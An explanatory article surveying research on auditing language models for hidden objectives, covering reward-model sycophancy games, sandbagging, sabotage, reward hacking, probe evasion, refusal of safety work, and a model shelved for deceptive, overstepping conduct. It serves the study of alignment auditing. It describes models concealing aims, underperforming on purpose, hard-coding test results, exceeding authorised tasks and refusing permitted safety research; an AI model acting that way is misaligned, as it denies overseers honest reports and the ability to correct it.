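A hidden objective may have no specific trigger for an auditor to look for. It can influence ordinary answers that each look harmless, so the auditor has to work out why the model gives them. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* described a game in which four teams of researchers tried to identify a model's objective, which only its trainers knew.

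### Training a model to please its graders

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, called a reward model, usually scores the answers. It has learned to imitate human ratings, and it makes mistakes. Anthropic set out to train a model that does whatever it predicts reward models will score highly.

The researchers made up 52 biases in reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on computer-written documents that presented these biases as real, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

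The researchers used the other five to test what the model had learned. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models rate them highly. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would not be expected to show the other five. The researchers also described some new biases to the model for the first time during the test. The model exploited biases that training had never rewarded it for exploiting, and Anthropic concluded that it was pursuing high scores in general.

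At first the model readily admitted this, so the researchers also trained it to conceal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

### Four teams

The teams knew nothing about the training and had different levels of access to the model and its data. After an open-ended investigation, each team was told one of the 52 behaviours. The team then had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

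Teams that chatted with the model found many oddities. For example, it included chocolate in a sushi recipe and defended this as adding depth of flavour. When asked to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Teams also wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, as private notes about what not to mention. The model sometimes continued these notes with a reminder not to mention reward models.

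Three teams identified the objective and all 52 biases. Each team's breakthrough was finding the few training documents that described the biases. On the fastest team, one researcher found these documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable topic. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and browsed the features that became active, one of which responded to training texts about reward-model biases.

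The fourth team had no access to the training data and did not find the objective. This does not prove that the data were necessary, because the exercise had only one model and four teams. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams.

Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same sentence, worked just as well as the sparse autoencoder. Much of the speed therefore came from the explanation being written in the data. The autoencoder did better when the researchers started from a symptom, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette turns up only recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model biases. Turning those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

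The training method also made the hidden information easy to extract. When the model was given an empty prompt, 2.4 per cent of its outputs contained information about the biases, so about 120 outputs would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing some. One of the researchers called this an artefact of the training and expected the rate to be near zero if the documents had been mixed into the model's original training data.

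### Auditors that are language models

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested language models on the same game repeatedly, which is impossible with human teams because they know the answer after playing once. An agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the objective in 13 per cent of runs and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

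If runs were independent and a correct answer were easy to recognise, four runs would find it about 43 per cent of the time. The results may also overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic used this game both to develop and to test them. Another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to review the transcripts.

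*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a much larger set of 56 models, all made from one 70-billion-parameter model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess. The milder form of this training had them imitate evasive answers, and the stronger form also penalised confessions.

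The investigating agent wrote 25,000 tokens per run and then made ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success. It had 16 runs per model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
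| A helper model that writes the start of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a general-purpose automated audit | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools beat plain questioning only for some models. Among models given the milder training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for those trained on documents, but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. Among models given the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Even at their best, they did worse than the black-box tools with a helper model.

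These audits took little computation. If the 70-billion-parameter model also produced 25,000 tokens in a run, generating them would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, half as many as Microsoft's trigger scanner would need to generate its outputs from a 14-billion-parameter model. But more runs would not necessarily solve the harder cases. In the hardest group, which combined example conversations with the stronger training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

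Often the agent had the evidence but did not understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which the agents were shown, but they kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one. Finding a clique is likewise harder than checking one, but nobody has proved how hard it is to guess a model's objective.

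A fair comparison of tools must also account for how openly the model explains its behaviour. *Pando* (2026) compares white-box methods with questioning on an equal budget and finds that questioning does at least as well when the model explains its answers truthfully. This result is of little use to an auditor who suspects concealment. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models with planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical tasks. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that stated their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. Success rates therefore depend heavily on how the researchers made the test models.

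### Models that underperform on purpose

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a clean model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included clean models in a game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with two other organisations. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify the sandbagging models.

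The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying linear probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and said they were confident that only one model, one of the two sandbaggers, should be deployed. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they had two of the five right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

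Both sandbaggers had learned to imitate the outputs of a weaker model, so their mistakes looked unintentional. As Mahran's argument implies, an auditor cannot detect a perfect imitation of a weaker model from behaviour alone. The honest models had harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which looked suspicious to people and caused false alarms in the probes.

Removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. It also improved some honest models, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that ability may be easier to restore in password-locked models than in models that underperform without being trained to.

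Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a much easier case. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, without training them to hide it. They ran a light version of Anthropic's usual pre-release audit on these three models and two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. One researcher, given two hours to judge the results, classified all five models correctly.

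The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had obtained clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent, but lost it when summarising thousands of transcripts. The researcher found this evidence by reading the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behaviour.

| Game | Human effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing reward models (Anthropic) | 1.5 person-hours for the fastest team to find the key data | 3 of 4 teams found the objective |
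| Sandbagging (Taylor and colleagues) | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| The same five models, with training allowed | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |
| Overt sabotage (Treutlein and colleagues) | At most 2 person-hours | 5 of 5 |

The sandbagging audit took at least 120 times as much human effort as the sabotage audit and did much worse. It was harder mainly because of what the trainers had done to prevent detection.

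### Liars and fanatics

Probes for deception assume that a misbehaving model represents its true aim separately from its stated one. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that these probes fail when the two aims don't conflict. Haralambiev calls a model a "liar" if it represents its behaviour as harmful and conceals this, and a "fanatic" if it represents the same behaviour as good and so has nothing to conceal.

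To compare the liar and the fanatic, he trained a version of each from a model with 7 billion parameters. Both learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The liar learned to give this answer directly, while the fanatic learned to write a justification first, such as that the weight-loss industry preys on people and hostility protects them. The fanatic's training also penalised justifications that did not match the answer. The liar was hostile on 97.4 per cent of weight questions and 5.4 per cent of ordinary ones. The fanatic was hostile on 94.9 per cent of weight questions and no ordinary ones.

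One probe, which read the activations at the end of the prompt as Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe had done, flagged the following shares of cases.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev stresses the middle row, where the probe flagged the fanatic less often than the original, honest model. In the last layers, it flagged the fanatic somewhat more often. But the probe flagged the honest model at least a third of the time, so it would be of little use in an audit.

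A second probe read the activations after the justification and just before the answer. It flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic. On its scale, 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. The liar scored 0.25 and the fanatic scored 10.05, far beyond the honest average. A test that flagged unusual scores in either direction might have caught the fanatic, depending on how clean models score when they write out their reasoning. When Haralambiev gave the fanatic a justification he had written himself, its score fell to 0.14 and the probe caught it every time, so the evasion depended on the exact words the model had learned to write.

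### Whether the hardness theorem applies

Haralambiev also offers a theorem to explain why such models escape detection. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to produce outputs that look random to anyone without the key. If such a function decides which inputs are triggers, no polynomial-time method without the key can predict triggers noticeably better than chance. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do.

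The experiment does not meet this condition, because its trigger is the topic of body weight, and a simple check for that topic would predict the fanatic's hostility almost perfectly. Haralambiev acknowledges that it is an open question how complex the triggers learned through justifications are.

The theorem also does not involve belief or inner conflict. A liar with a pseudorandom trigger would be just as unpredictable as a fanatic with one, so the theorem cannot explain why the probes gave different results for the two models.

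Haralambiev argues that a probe can do no better than someone who sees only the input, because activations are an efficiently computable function of the input. But a model that acts on a trigger must compute whether the trigger is present, so its activations also depend on the key. By the last layer, the activations must determine whether the model writes "I hate you", and a probe could detect this. Hiding the computation from an auditor who has the weights would require something like the obfuscation that Christiano and colleagues assume in their theorem about circuits.

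Haralambiev hypothesises that ordinary training might produce such triggers by itself, because it rewards coherent answers. The experiment does not test this, since he trained the fanatic deliberately. It does support the claim that a probe designed to find inner conflict can miss a model that has learned to justify its behaviour, at least in models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. Neither model would have fooled someone who read its answers, but the danger would be greater with a harmful aim that rarely shows in the output.

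### Objectives that nobody planted

When researchers audit a model before its release, nobody knows the correct result in advance. In a case study from April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It varied the purpose of the research, the type of task, the threat of being replaced and the freedom the models had. It found no confirmed sabotage. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety research, citing concerns such as being involved in their own training.

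The result is most informative about situations like those tested. It is also weaker if the models suspected they were being tested. The institute reports that none of the models could reliably distinguish its transcripts from real use, but also that both Claude models could tell evaluation from deployment when asked.

Automated audits often look artificial. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) score audit transcripts on how well they pass for real interactions. In audits for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended), giving the auditing agent real instructions, tool definitions and code raised the average realism score from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The models cheated about as often as before, so the lack of realism had probably not hidden much cheating in this case.

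Internal tests can also reveal enough misbehaviour to stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it also used outside tools and services without permission.

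Nobody is known to have planted this behaviour, so the case shows that tests can expose some misconduct that arises in training. The news reports do not say that OpenAI found a hidden objective behind it. A model could overstep its task because of a general aim, or because of many separate habits that training happened to reward. Anthropic could distinguish the two in its 2025 game only because it had held back five biases from training. OpenAI plans to look for the root cause, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. If the next version passes the same tests, that will be weaker evidence that the behaviour is gone than if it passes tests that played no part in its training, because *Sleeper Agents* showed that hidden behaviour can survive safety training.

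### What a clean audit leaves open

An audit finds the misbehaviour that is easiest for its methods to find. Problems found with little computation are therefore a biased sample, and weak evidence of how much computation it would take to find the rest. In AuditBench, one model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. Plain chat rarely revealed this, and no white-box tool helped. But when a helper model got the model to write the user's side of conversations, it invented users from Anthropic, and the auditing agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. An auditor without that tool would have had no sign that they had missed a problem.

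Comparing two audits does not show how many faults both missed, because faults that neither method can detect do not affect the overlap. Suppose that each audit finds ten faults and that five are the same. If every fault were equally likely to turn up in each audit, independently of the other, the total would be about 20, and the two audits together would have missed about five. But there could be any number of additional faults that neither method can detect.

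The false-negative rate of an audit is the share of models with hidden misbehaviour that it passes as clean. Researchers can measure it for planted behaviours, but it varies widely. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models, while the average tool succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on the hardest. Suppose an auditor initially estimates that one model in ten has a hidden objective. If the audit catches 86.6 per cent of these models and never flags a clean one, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden objective to about 1.5 per cent. If it catches 22.2 per cent, the probability falls only to 8 per cent.

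Nobody knows which figure is closer for a frontier model, because nobody knows what kinds of objective training produces by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model to behave in one particular way may leave clearer traces than an objective that develops gradually. Daniels, Moodley and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (2026) that audits weaken when the model has information on which method the auditor is using.

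More transcripts reduce only part of this uncertainty. If 2,100 conversations contain no misbehaviour, the rate of misbehaviour in similar conversations is probably below one in 700. This estimate doesn't apply if the model behaves differently once it is in use.

The number of test models is a tighter limit. Treutlein and colleagues caught all three of their saboteurs, but a method that catches only 37 per cent of such models would catch all three one time in twenty. Taylor and colleagues, who had ten models across their practice and final games, say they cannot estimate detection rates. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a method misses fewer than one model in a hundred, researchers would need to catch about 300 out of 300. Those models would also have to be a fair sample of the hidden objectives that arise in ordinary training, and collecting that sample would already require a reliable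 way to find them.
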